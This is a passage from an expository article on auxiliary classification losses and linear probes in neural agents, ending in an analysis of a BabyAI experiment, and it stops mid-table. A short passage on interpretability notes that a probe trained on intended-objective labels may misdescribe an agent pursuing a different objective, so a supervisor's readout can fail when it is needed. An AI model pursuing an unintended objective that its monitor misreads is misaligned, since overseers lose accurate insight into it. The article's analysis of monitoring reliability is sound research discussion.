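# Interpretability and task performance when auxiliary classification losses shape an agent's hidden states

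## How a classifier that reads hidden states becomes part of training

Training adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numbers that define its computation) to reduce its error on a main task, such as reaching an object in a maze. An engineer can attach a small classifier that predicts some fact about the situation from the network's internal activations, and add the classifier's error, called an auxiliary classification loss, to the task error. Training then reduces the two together, so the classifier's error also shapes the network.

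Some researchers include the classifier in training because they want internal states that an outsider can read. Others mainly want a better network and expect the extra labels to help it learn. Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020) had both reasons in *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained an agent to name its current objective while following written instructions in BabyAI, a simple grid world.

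### Agents, hidden states and linear classifiers

An agent is a trained system that chooses actions in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, and a learned rule called the policy assigns a probability to each available action. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. When the policy is a neural network, the hidden state, written h, is the vector of activations the network computes between observation and action.

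Many tasks demand memory. An agent with the instruction to visit a ball and then a box may face the same view before and after it has reached the ball, and yet it ought to act differently. A recurrent network supplies the memory by computing each hidden state from the new observation together with the previous hidden state. In the simplest version,

h_t = tanh(A x_t + U h_(t−1) + c),

where x_t is the input at step t, A and U are matrices of learned weights, c is a learned vector, and tanh squashes every entry into the range between −1 and 1. Two common variants, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM), add learned gates that control how much of the old state survives. If the agent keeps track of whether it has reached the ball, the record has to be somewhere in h_t. It may be spread over many entries, and the entries come without labels.

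A linear classifier is the simplest tool for finding such a record. It multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row for each possible answer, then adds a vector of offsets b to get one score per answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Cross-entropy measures the classifier's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The cross-entropy is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Fitting the classifier means adjusting W and b to minimize the average cross-entropy over many labelled examples.

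### Reading a finished network

The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), which used such classifiers to examine networks that had already finished training. The networks read sums written out in words, with brackets, and predicted the result. A GRU with only 15 hidden units did this well, and the researchers wanted to know what procedure it used. Plots of single units gave only hints. For example, two units changed sharply whenever the sum switched from adding to subtracting, but one of them had hardly any influence on the network's answer.

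Hupkes and colleagues described two procedures that could solve the sums and worked out what each would have to store. A recursive procedure solves each bracket separately and stores the intermediate results. A cumulative procedure keeps one running total and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. After the word "three" in "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", the recursive procedure must store −1, the value inside the current bracket, while the cumulative procedure must store 6, which is five minus two plus three. To test whether the network follows either procedure, they used linear models to recover each procedure's values from the hidden states. Over 5,000 expressions of nine numbers, the recovered values had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative targets and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Classifiers also recovered whether the network was adding or subtracting, with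 accuracies of 0.98 to 1.0 on expressions of up to five numbers and 0.93 on expressions of nine. The match with the cumulative procedure was poor where the brackets nested to the right, and the decoded total changed gradually where the procedure's total would jump. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative procedure.

They kept the classifier linear so that it would read out information already there without doing complex computation of its own. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how language models reason about code, gives the same justification, noting that a more expressive classifier can do part of the work itself and make an answer appear available at an earlier layer. But using a linear classifier makes a low score ambiguous. Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy as a sign that the network does not represent the fact. *Mechanistic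 Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is more careful, and allows that the fact may be present in a form that no linear classifier can read.

Information can be present in a hidden state and still be very hard for a classifier to read. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of raw image data. The printout contains more information, but a person could not use it to recognise the danger. By a theorem of information theory, each successive layer of a network can hold no more information about the correct label than the layer before it. Yet when Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers, which they call probes, to ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, the probes misclassified 94 per cent of test images at the first block of layers and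 only 31 per cent at the last. The later layers made the label easier to read without adding information about it. An auxiliary loss has the same limit. It can make a network keep information it would otherwise discard, or make existing information easier to read, but it cannot supply information that the inputs lack.

Alain and Bengio compare their probes, which measure a network without changing it, to thermometers. An auxiliary loss, in the sense used here, changes the network whose hidden states the classifier reads. The field's vocabulary can obscure this difference, since *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a workshop report, lists "auxiliary task" next to "diagnostic classifier" among the names for reading a trained network.

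### Adding the classifier's error to the loss

The change takes one line:

L = L_task + β L_class.

L_task is the loss for the main task, L_class is the classifier's cross-entropy, and β is a weight that the experimenter chooses, which some papers write as λ or w. At β = 0, the network trains on its task alone. A larger β increases the influence of the classifier's loss on the parameters. Because the two losses have different scales, β = 1 may have a negligible effect in one experiment and an overwhelming effect in another.

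The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, and a training step moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The classifier's effect on the network depends on where its gradient may flow and on what the policy takes as input, and three arrangements are common.

With a stop-gradient, the classifier trains alongside the network, but its gradients don't flow back into the hidden state. The network is therefore the same as it would have been without the classifier, and β affects only how fast the classifier learns. Alain and Bengio used this setting. It is the natural control for the other two because it measures what a classifier can read from an agent that the classifier hasn't changed.

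A side head lets the classifier's gradient reach the hidden state h. The policy and the classifier both take h as input, so training shapes h to suit both. The policy, however, never receives the classifier's output. It may come to rely on the part of h that carries the label, or it may use only the rest. In the second case, the classifier can predict the correct objective at every step even though the part of h that carries the label has no effect on the agent's choices. The agent of van der Meer and colleagues has a side head.

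A concept bottleneck removes that freedom. The network computes label probabilities from the hidden state, and the policy receives those probabilities in place of h. Changing a label from "ball" to "box" changes the policy's input, so a person can overwrite a label and see what the agent does. The policy also loses any information the labels leave out, so the designer has to supply a set of labels that contains enough information for the task. If the only label is the agent's current target, for example, the policy receives no information about where the walls are.

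### One gradient step

Suppose the side head is a two-class classifier that reads the hidden state h = (0.2, 0.4). Its weights are the identity matrix and it has no offsets, so the scores for the two classes are 0.2 and 0.4. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. If class 1 is correct, the classifier has given the wrong class the higher probability, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80.

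For a linear classifier with softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient on the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector of correct ones. Here that is (0.45, 0.55) − (1, 0) = (−0.55, 0.55), and because the weights are the identity, the gradient on h is the same. With β = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the classification term moves h by (0.055, −0.055), to about (0.255, 0.345). The probability of class 1 rises to 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.74, but class 2 is still more probable. A second step moves h to about (0.307, 0.293), and the classifier's output changes to class 1.

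With a stop-gradient, h would have stayed at (0.2, 0.4) and only the classifier's weights would have changed. A step of 0.1 on the weights lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.79. With more steps, the classifier could fit this one example without any change to the network, but it may not be able to fit many examples at once. If the network produces the same h in two situations with different labels, no choice of weights can separate them. Even hidden states that differ may be arranged so that no linear classifier sorts them all correctly. A side head can overcome both problems, provided the inputs differ, because its gradient can change the hidden states themselves.

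The effect on behaviour depends on how the policy uses h. The first step raised one entry of h and lowered the other by the same amount, so their sum is still 0.6. A policy that depended only on the sum would choose as before, but one that depended on the difference would be affected by the full change, even though the task didn't require it.

Real training updates the parameters that produce h, rather than h itself. The gradient reaches them by passing backwards through the network and, in a recurrent network, through earlier time steps. The network uses the same parameters for every input, so an update that improves one hidden state disturbs many others. The task loss also changes these parameters at the same time. A step that ends at exactly (0.255, 0.345) is therefore an idealisation of training. Researchers can, however, apply such a step directly to the activations of a running network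 and leave its parameters fixed, as Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did with a language model in *Under the Hood*.

### Four senses of "interpretability"

Claims that an auxiliary loss made a network more interpretable usually rest on decodability, which is how accurately a probe recovers the chosen fact from the hidden states. The probe should be a new one, fitted after training with the network frozen. The original classifier and the network adapted to each other throughout training, so that classifier's accuracy mainly shows that the two fit together.

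Decoding a fact from a hidden state doesn't show whether that fact affects the network's behaviour. Causal use is the extent to which behaviour changes when someone alters or removes the information in the hidden state. Hupkes and colleagues, for example, found a unit that tracked addition and subtraction but had almost no influence on the answer. *From Brewing to Resolution* fits a probe to each hidden state and also transfers the state into a setting without the original code, to check whether the model's own remaining layers can decode the answer. This second test is closer to measuring use than a probe's score is, because the model's own layers do the decoding, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the state in the original run.

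Probe accuracy alone cannot show whether a readout is useful to a person. Suppose a supervisor watches the predicted objective to stop an agent that has confused its instructions. A readout that is right on 98 per cent of steps will still fail when the supervisor needs it if the other 2 per cent are the steps where the agent is confused. Testing usefulness requires an experiment that compares people who have the readout with people who do not.

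In its most demanding sense, interpretability means a true account of why the agent acted. Van der Meer and colleagues adopt a distinction between a justification, which is a reason that can be given for a decision without any link to how the system works, and an interpretation, which should reflect how the agent reached the decision. They grant that naming the current target does not directly justify individual moves. Another difficulty is that the labels normally come from the task, so they record the objective the agent should have at each step. If the agent pursues a different objective, a classifier trained on these labels may still name the intended one and so misdescribe the agent.

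### Average score and behaviour shift

Task performance needs a similar separation, between an agent's average score and its behaviour. Most experiments report an average, such as the share of episodes in which the agent succeeds. Suppose two agents each complete 80 out of 100 instructions. One fails the other 20 by visiting objects in the wrong order, while the second never touches a wrong object but runs out of time. Their averages are equal, but a warehouse operator would much prefer one agent to the other. Behaviour shift is any change in what an agent does, including changes that cancel out in the score. Van der Meer and colleagues found such a shift with some unfamiliar objects, where their modified agent failed outright less often and timed out more. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that the auxiliary loss did not change the agent's behaviour.

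Adding the loss can improve performance on the main task, even though the network must do two jobs with the same number of parameters. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation in the game Flappy Bird from simulated distance measurements. A linear side head had to recover the bird's height, vertical speed and rotation, using squared error instead of cross-entropy because these are quantities rather than classes. Prediction error on the main task fell as β rose, up to β = 64, the highest value reported. The improvement was roughly equivalent to doubling the network's size. Training also became more stable. Among networks with 256 hidden units, 62.5 per cent of those with the side head finished training without diverging, compared with 10 per cent of those without it.

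This network predicts but chooses no actions, so the result concerns a model, not an agent. The labels were also about as helpful as labels can be, because the bird's height and speed largely determine what it will sense next. The result might be very different with a label irrelevant to the task or a network with little spare capacity. This leaves open when the second loss does harm and what benefits it brings.

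## What theory predicts about the cost of a second objective

An auxiliary loss reduces the agent's task performance only when it and the task loss have different optimal values for the same part of the network. A case small enough to solve by hand shows how large the reduction can be and what eliminates it.

### One number with two targets

Suppose the entire hidden state is a single number h. The task loss is (h − a)², so the task goes best at h = a, while the classifier's loss is (h − b)², which is lowest at h = b. (Squared error replaces cross-entropy here because it gives exact formulas.) Training minimizes

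(h − a)² + β(h − b)².

The derivative is zero when (h − a) + β(h − b) = 0, which gives

h = (a + βb)/(1 + β).

The optimum is a weighted average of the two targets. Putting it back into the two losses gives a task cost of (β/(1 + β))²(a − b)² and a classification cost of (a − b)²/(1 + β)². For a = 0 and b = 1, the values are:

| β | h | Task cost | Classification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
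| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.826 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.826 | 0.008 |

A small β improves readability with little harm to task performance. At β = 0.1, the classification loss falls by 0.174 and the task loss rises by only 0.008, because the task loss is almost flat near its minimum. For small β, the task loss rises roughly as β² and the classification loss falls roughly as 2β. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the classification loss by another 0.576 but adds 0.242 to the task loss, a much smaller improvement per unit of added task loss.

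If the network has a second number, so that the policy reads only h₁ and the classifier reads only h₂, training can set h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and both losses are zero at every β. The label is then perfectly readable from h₂, but the policy doesn't use it, as can happen with any side head.

The one-number case exaggerates the conflict because it fixes the classifier's weights. A real classifier can learn to rescale and shift h, so the conflict remains only if the two targets vary across inputs in ways that no rescaling or shift can reconcile.

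### Spare capacity and useful labels

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses a linear network with a shared hidden layer of width q and k tasks, each with its own output weights. If q is at least k, every task can reach its own lowest loss at the same time, whatever the loss weights. If q is smaller than k, and no task's best predictions are a linear combination of the others', the tasks compete. The paper adds that sufficiently wide nonlinear networks also avoid this competition. In experiments on networks that learned from several domains of data at once, *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) likewise found less interference as capacity grew, though each further increase helped less.

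The choice of label matters too, and Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives an inequality that covers both conditions. With one task target Y₁ and one label Y₂, it reads

I(h; Y₁) + I(h; Y₂) ≤ C + I(Y₁; Y₂).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and C is the most information about the input that h can hold. Suppose Y₁ and Y₂ are each the result of a fair coin flip, which carries one bit, and C is also one bit. If the flips are independent, the right-hand side is 1, so a hidden state that records the label completely can hold no information about the task. If both come from the same flip, the right-hand side is 2 and h can record both in full. If C is raised to two bits, h can also record two independent flips in full.

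The inequality shows that some trade-offs are unavoidable, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the limit. An engineer also can't find C by counting hidden units, because real-valued activations can in principle hold very many bits.

Adding a label that the task needs should therefore do little harm to task performance, because the network has to keep the information anyway. The current objective in BabyAI is such a label. A small language model that has to carry many labels, most of them irrelevant to its task, is closer to the extreme where the auxiliary loss does the most harm. Even a useful label may reduce performance somewhat, because the policy may work well with the current objective encoded in a tangled, nonlinear form, and the auxiliary loss makes the network rearrange it when the task doesn't require that.

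### Limited training time

Real training stops before it reaches an optimum, so an auxiliary loss can help by speeding up learning even if it leaves the best possible result unchanged. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, increasing θ lowers both losses. Between 0 and 10, increasing θ still lowers the main loss but raises the auxiliary loss.

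With a = 10, b = 0, β = 1, a step size of 0.01 and a start at θ = −20, gradient descent on the main loss alone needs 55 steps to reach θ = 0, while descent on the sum needs 40. But the sum settles at θ = 5, where the main loss is 25, as the formula above predicts. The run with the auxiliary loss has the lower main loss for about 80 steps and the higher main loss after that. An experimenter would therefore report that the auxiliary loss helps if they stopped at step 50, but that it hurts if they stopped at step 200.

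Switching off the auxiliary loss at θ = 0 would keep the early lead and still let θ reach 10. Du and colleagues propose to find the right moment with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients,

cos φ = (g₁ · g₂)/(‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖),

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Their rule adds the auxiliary gradient to the shared parameters only when the cosine is not negative. With small enough steps, they prove, a version of the rule that scales the auxiliary gradient by the cosine converges to a local minimum of the main loss. They make no promise about speed, and they give examples in which the rule slows learning down.

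Agents in small grid worlds provided another test of the cosine rule. The auxiliary loss rewarded agreement with a teacher, an agent trained earlier in the same layout when it still contained a 10-point reward. The new task offered only 5-point rewards, so the teacher's advice was useful at first and misleading later. After 10,000 steps, agents that learned from reward alone scored slightly more than 1 point. Agents trained on the plain sum of the two losses learned quickly but levelled off at 1 point, while agents trained with the cosine rule averaged 3 points. When the teacher was perfect, however, the rule did worse than the plain sum because noise in the gradients made good advice hard to recognise. Imitating a teacher directly affects the choice of action, so it may cause more conflict than a side head would.

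The rule also has a drawback when readable states are themselves a goal. It protects task performance by ignoring the classifier whenever the two conflict, so it gives up readability wherever improving it would hurt the task.

### Gradient conflict and attempts to remove it

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, treat all the losses as equally important. They say two gradients conflict when the cosine between them is negative. Conflict alone isn't harmful in their account, because a small enough step against the summed gradient still lowers the summed loss. It becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes a finite step help the dominant task less, and harm the other task more, than the gradients indicate.

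Their remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − ((g₁ · g₂)/‖g₂‖²) g₂, if g₁ · g₂ < 0,

and likewise for g₂. Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), whose cosine is −0.71. Their plain sum is (0, 1), which to a first approximation makes no progress on the first task. PCGrad turns g₁ into (0.5, 0.5) and g₂ into (0, 1), and a step along their sum, (0.5, 1.5), makes progress on both. Yet projection cannot create capacity. When the hidden state is one number, the two gradients lie on the same line, so once h is between a and b the projection deletes both and training stops.

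Yu and colleagues reported large gains, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. Later evaluations were less favourable. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding the losses, with standard regularization and stabilization, matched or beat the specialised methods in common supervised and reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularizers. *Recon* (2023) found that gradient surgery reduced the number of conflicts only slightly and sometimes increased it. It proposed giving each task its own copy of the parameters where conflict is worst, which amounts to adding the second number in the toy case.

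How often tasks conflict seems to depend on scale. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in vision networks and small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training, where the gradients of different tasks are mostly aligned or nearly perpendicular. That finding concerns mixtures of training data, so it may not carry over to classifiers attached to hidden states.

The gradient cosine is also an imperfect guide to whether two objectives share information. Khan proves that in a linear model with Gaussian data, a suitably rescaled gradient cosine has the same sign as the correlation between the two targets. But a target and its negative have a cosine of −1 even though they contain the same information, and a classifier with its own output weights could flip the sign. A negative cosine is therefore a reason to check task performance, but it can't by itself establish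 a lasting loss of performance.

### Trade-offs that no value of β can reach

Experimenters usually map the trade-off by training networks at several values of β. The best achievable pairs of task loss and classification loss form the Pareto frontier, on which neither loss can fall unless the other rises. A weighted sum may miss part of it. Suppose training could produce only three networks, with these pairs of losses:

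- A: task loss 0, classification loss 1
- B: task loss 1, classification loss 0
- C: task loss 0.6, classification loss 0.6

The weighted sums are β for A, 1 for B and 0.6 + 0.6β for C. C has a lower sum than A only if β exceeds 1.5, and a lower sum than B only if β is below 0.67. No β satisfies both conditions, so the minimum switches from A to B as β passes 1, even though neither is better than C on both losses. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states the general rule that a weighted sum finds only the convex part of the frontier, not parts that bend inward.

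Hu and colleagues show that such gaps arise even in linear networks that are too narrow for their tasks. In their example, with three tasks and one hidden unit, the most balanced solution lies on a part of the frontier that no weighting reaches. This doesn't show that a task loss and a single classifier loss would have the same problem. In the one-number case above, the frontier is convex, so each point can be reached with a suitable β. The problem may also be uncommon in practice. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen weights matched the specialised methods across language and vision tasks.

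When a sweep over β jumps, the experimenter could find C by minimizing the classification loss under a fixed ceiling on the task loss. Hu and colleagues propose randomization instead. Choosing A or B by coin flip gives an average of 0.5 on each loss, which is lower than C's, but the agent would be unreadable to a supervisor half the time.

### The dispute over a general trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls many researchers' assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate a "myth". The paper criticises a widely known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that depicts this trade-off with no data behind it and no units on its axes. Rudin's main counterexample is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, which depends on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list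 of three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, and Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build. The evidence from comparisons is mixed but mostly shows small differences. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues found that the best opaque method beat the main transparent one by an average of less than 5 per cent in accuracy across 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks.

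Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why requiring interpretability can reduce accuracy in some cases and not in others. They treat interpretability as a constraint that limits learning to a subset of the available classifiers, and they split a learned classifier's error rate into two parts. Approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the permitted set, which cannot fall when the set shrinks. Estimation error is the additional error from choosing a classifier using limited data, and it often falls when there are fewer candidates.

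Suppose the unrestricted set of classifiers has an approximation error of 5 per cent and an estimation error of 6 per cent, while the interpretable set has 7 and 2. The interpretable classifier then has the lower total error, 9 per cent against 11. With far more data, both estimation errors shrink towards zero, and the totals approach 7 per cent for the interpretable set and 5 for the unrestricted set. That gap would disappear if the interpretable set contained a classifier as good as the best in the larger set. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) accordingly limits the trade-off to cases where no accurate model is interpretable.

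Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that requiring interpretability can make learning computationally harder. Some simple logical formulas are intractable to learn under standard assumptions, but an algorithm can efficiently learn an equivalent formula that is much longer and harder to read.

An auxiliary loss fits this framework only partly. It penalizes unreadable networks but doesn't forbid them, and it adds labels that may help the network learn, which the analysis doesn't consider. Rudin's examples are also models that a person can read from input to output, which is a much stronger property than having one decodable fact in a hidden state. Neither side of the dispute establishes how much, if at all, a side head will reduce task performance.

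### When the labels are all the policy receives

In a concept bottleneck, the policy receives only the labels, so the loss in task performance depends on which situations the labels fail to distinguish. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) treats a set of labels as a state abstraction, a rule that groups states and lets the policy respond only to the group. A label is relevant to decisions if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

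Their bound uses Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ per step. Let ε be the largest difference in Q, for any action, between two states that share the same labels. Then the best policy based on the labels loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

in expected reward from any starting state, compared with the best policy that sees everything. Raman and colleagues take this result from earlier work on state abstraction by Abel and colleagues. It assumes that the labels are correct and that the agent uses them as well as possible, so errors in predicting labels or in learning the policy come on top.

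One of their examples has four positions in a ring. The agent may step left, stay or step right, and it earns 1 point per step at positions 1 and 3. A label for whether the position is even separates the good positions from the bad ones. All states with the same label have the same Q-values, so ε = 0 and the agent loses no reward. A label for whether the position is divisible by 3 groups position 1 with 2 and 4, so the agent needlessly leaves position 1 and its average reward falls from 9.5 to 9.1.

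The bound can be extremely loose. This example uses γ = 0.9, and the second label gives ε = 1.9, so the bound allows a loss of up to 380, although no policy can earn more than 10 and the true loss is at most 0.9. The bound is most useful when ε is zero or close to it. It is also fragile. Raman and colleagues show that wrong labels in a single state can merge the two most different states, however accurate the labels are elsewhere.

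These limits do not apply to an agent with a side head, because its policy can still use everything in h. For such an agent, a large ε instead indicates that the readout omits distinctions that matter to the agent's decisions.

### Whether the added term is reward shaping

Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards to guide its learning. After presenting their loss, van der Meer and colleagues remark that "this regularization term" can be interpreted as a form of reward shaping, citing a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. It is unclear which term they mean, because the previous sentence is about a different kind of regularization, computed from the current policy. If they mean their own classification term, the comparison is misleading.

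Ng and colleagues proved that one kind of extra reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a long discounted run, each Φ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s), and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. That amount doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

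The classification term doesn't change the reward. Its gradient goes directly into the hidden state, and the agent gets no reward for steering towards states where its objective is easy to read. The best policies in the environment are therefore the same as before, but the network may no longer be able to represent them, or training may no longer find them. The theorem doesn't rule out either problem, because it covers changes to the reward, not how a network divides its capacity. Rewarding the agent for the classifier's accuracy wouldn't restore the guarantee, because such a reward would not generally have the required form. An agent could also collect that reward by lingering wherever its objective was easiest to classify.

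## An experiment with two matched agents in BabyAI

Van der Meer and colleagues trained two agents in BabyAI to follow the same written instructions, with the same network design and the same reward. One agent, called Aware, also had to name its current target object at every step, a label it needs for its task anyway. The other, called Baseline, learned from reward alone.

### The grid world and its instructions

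BabyAI is a simulated world of tiles that hold balls, boxes, keys, doors and walls. The agent sees the 7 × 7 block of tiles in front of it as symbols rather than pictures, with one number for the type of object on a tile and another for its colour. The difficulty lies in the instructions, which use a small, well-defined subset of English.

The simplest instruction names one object, as in "go to the red ball". Instructions in the experiment joined two or three of these with the words "before" and "after". Given "go to the green ball before go to the green box", the agent must reach the ball and then the box. Replacing "before" with "after" reverses the order. An agent that visits the objects in the wrong order fails, which ends the episode without a reward. If an instruction adds "twice" or "thrice", the objects move to new places when the agent arrives, and it must find the same object again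 before going on to the next. Every instruction also has a step limit, and the agent times out when it reaches that limit.

Van der Meer and colleagues built four levels from these parts:

| Level | Connecting words | Target objects | Repeat visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEFORE | before | 2 | no |
| MIXED-2 | before, after | 2 | no |
| BEFORE (REPEAT) | before | 2 | twice or thrice |
| MIXED-3 | before, after | 3 | no |

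In BEFORE, the agent can ignore the connecting word, because it must always visit the targets in the order they are mentioned. In the mixed levels, it has to take the word into account. Instructions with three targets group from the left, so "A before B after C" means C, then A, then B.

In BabyAI, an agent that finishes after n steps normally earns 1 − 0.9n/n_max, where n_max is the step limit, according to the technical report *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert et al., 2020). With a limit of 100, finishing in 11 steps earns 0.90 and finishing in 50 earns 0.55. Failures and timeouts both earn nothing, so an agent has no incentive to prefer one to the other.

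### The network and its labels

Both agents use the small version of BabyAI's standard network. A GRU encodes the instruction as a vector, and a convolutional network (a type designed for grids) processes the view. Two FiLM layers then combine them by scaling and shifting the visual features by amounts computed from the instruction. The result goes into an LSTM, which has 128 dimensions according to Hui and colleagues. One part of the network uses the LSTM's output to choose the action, and another uses it to estimate the future reward. The agents are trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy in steps and discourages any step that would change it too much.

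The Aware agent has one more part, a linear classifier attached as a side head. It maps the LSTM's hidden state to one score for each combination of type and colour. Three types and six colours, for example, would give 18 scores and about 2,300 weights.

A short program generates the labels from the instruction and a record of the visits so far. In the example above, the label is "green ball" until the agent reaches the ball and "green box" from then on. The agent sees neither the program nor the record, but the labels give it information that the Baseline lacks, because they mark where one part of the instruction ends and the next begins. In BEFORE (REPEAT), the label identifies the object but not how many visits remain, so predicting it requires only part of what the agent must remember.

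The combined loss is the PPO loss plus β times the classifier's cross-entropy. Van der Meer and colleagues call the PPO term a "reward function", but it must be a loss, because maximizing the sum would push the classifier towards wrong answers.

The paper gives no value for β and reports no runs that compare different values. *turbo-goggles*, van der Meer's code repository for his master's thesis, contains scripts for training the classifier, but its description doesn't mention β either. If the Aware agent performs as well as the Baseline, that may be because the two objectives are compatible or merely because β was low. The weight can't have been negligible, though, because the hidden states changed.

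### What a new classifier could read

To measure that change, van der Meer and colleagues froze both agents after training, ran each for a fixed number of episodes, and recorded the hidden state and the correct label at every step. They then fitted a new classifier, called a fresh probe, to each agent's recordings. It had the same form as the classifier used in training. Fitting a new one for each agent makes the comparison fairer, because the Baseline had no classifier of its own.

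The new classifier was more accurate on the Aware agent's states than on the Baseline's. On the Aware agent, it did slightly worse than the classifier from training, which the researchers attribute to the smaller amount of data. They report the accuracies only in a bar chart, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

The Baseline could score low even if it had kept track of its target. Suppose its hidden state separately records which object comes first, which comes second, and whether it has made the first visit. Together these facts determine the current target, but a linear classifier can't always identify it from them. Let the classifier give *a* points to the first object and *b* points to the second, plus an offset that depends on the object and on whether the first visit has happened. Before the first visit, the first object must score higher, both for "ball, then box"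 and for "box, then ball". Adding these two requirements cancels the offsets and leaves *a* > *b*. After the visit, the second object must score higher, and the same addition leaves *b* > *a*. These can't both hold, so the classifier must be wrong in at least one of the four cases.

An agent with hidden states like these could still follow its instructions perfectly, because its later layers can use nonlinear readouts. It is unknown whether the Baseline's hidden states have this form.

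One weakness of the comparison is that each agent's recordings came from its own behaviour. In BEFORE (REPEAT), the Baseline takes 50 steps per episode on average and the Aware agent 36, so the two classifiers learned from a different mix of situations. An agent that wanders until it times out may also pass through states that are harder to classify, which could account for part of the gap in that level. This is a much smaller problem in BEFORE and MIXED-2, where both agents nearly always succeed in about 11 steps.

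The researchers also don't report a baseline for a classifier that can identify the objects named in the instruction but not how far the agent has got. In a level with two targets, such a classifier would be right on about half the steps if both legs of the journey took equally long. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence that the hidden state tracks progress. The researchers don't mention whether they tested the new classifiers on episodes that weren't used to fit them.

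### Success on the trained levels

In three of the four levels, the auxiliary loss made almost no difference to success rates. Both agents' rates rounded to 100 per cent in BEFORE and MIXED-2 and were 98 per cent in MIXED-3. These scores leave little room for improvement, but they do show that the classifier did no visible damage at the β used, whose value is unknown. Van der Meer and colleagues had thought that the extra task might slow learning, but the Aware agent learned slightly faster in the two simplest levels.

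BEFORE (REPEAT) is harder, and the average success rate on it rose from 0.71 to 0.81. Timeouts fell from 21 to 9 per cent of episodes, which accounts for the whole gain, while outright failures rose from 8 to 10 per cent. The researchers suggest that an agent that separates objects more clearly can repeat a subtask more easily.

The gain may be an accident of training, however. The researchers trained each agent from "at least three" random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the sequence of episodes, and they report the mean and standard deviation across these runs. For two agents with three runs each and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is

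difference ± 2.78 × √((s₁² + s₂²)/3).

The standard deviations here are 0.03 for the Baseline and 0.10 for the Aware agent. The estimated gain is 0.10, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with either a large gain or a small loss. The interval for the change in episode length only just includes zero, ranging from 29 steps shorter to less than half a step longer.

### Twelve tests with unfamiliar objects

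The harder tests changed one object's colour, type, or both to something the agent had never seen. Researchers call such tests zero-shot because the agents had no chance to practise. Since only one object in the grid was unfamiliar, an agent could in principle identify it by elimination.

The table adds intervals to the success rates that van der Meer and colleagues report. The intervals come from the formula above and assume three seeds per agent.

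| Level | What is new | Baseline | Aware | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEFORE | Colour | 0.76 | 0.77 | +0.01 | −0.16 to 0.18 |
| BEFORE | Type | 0.22 | 0.35 | +0.13 | −0.14 to 0.40 |
| BEFORE | Both | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 |
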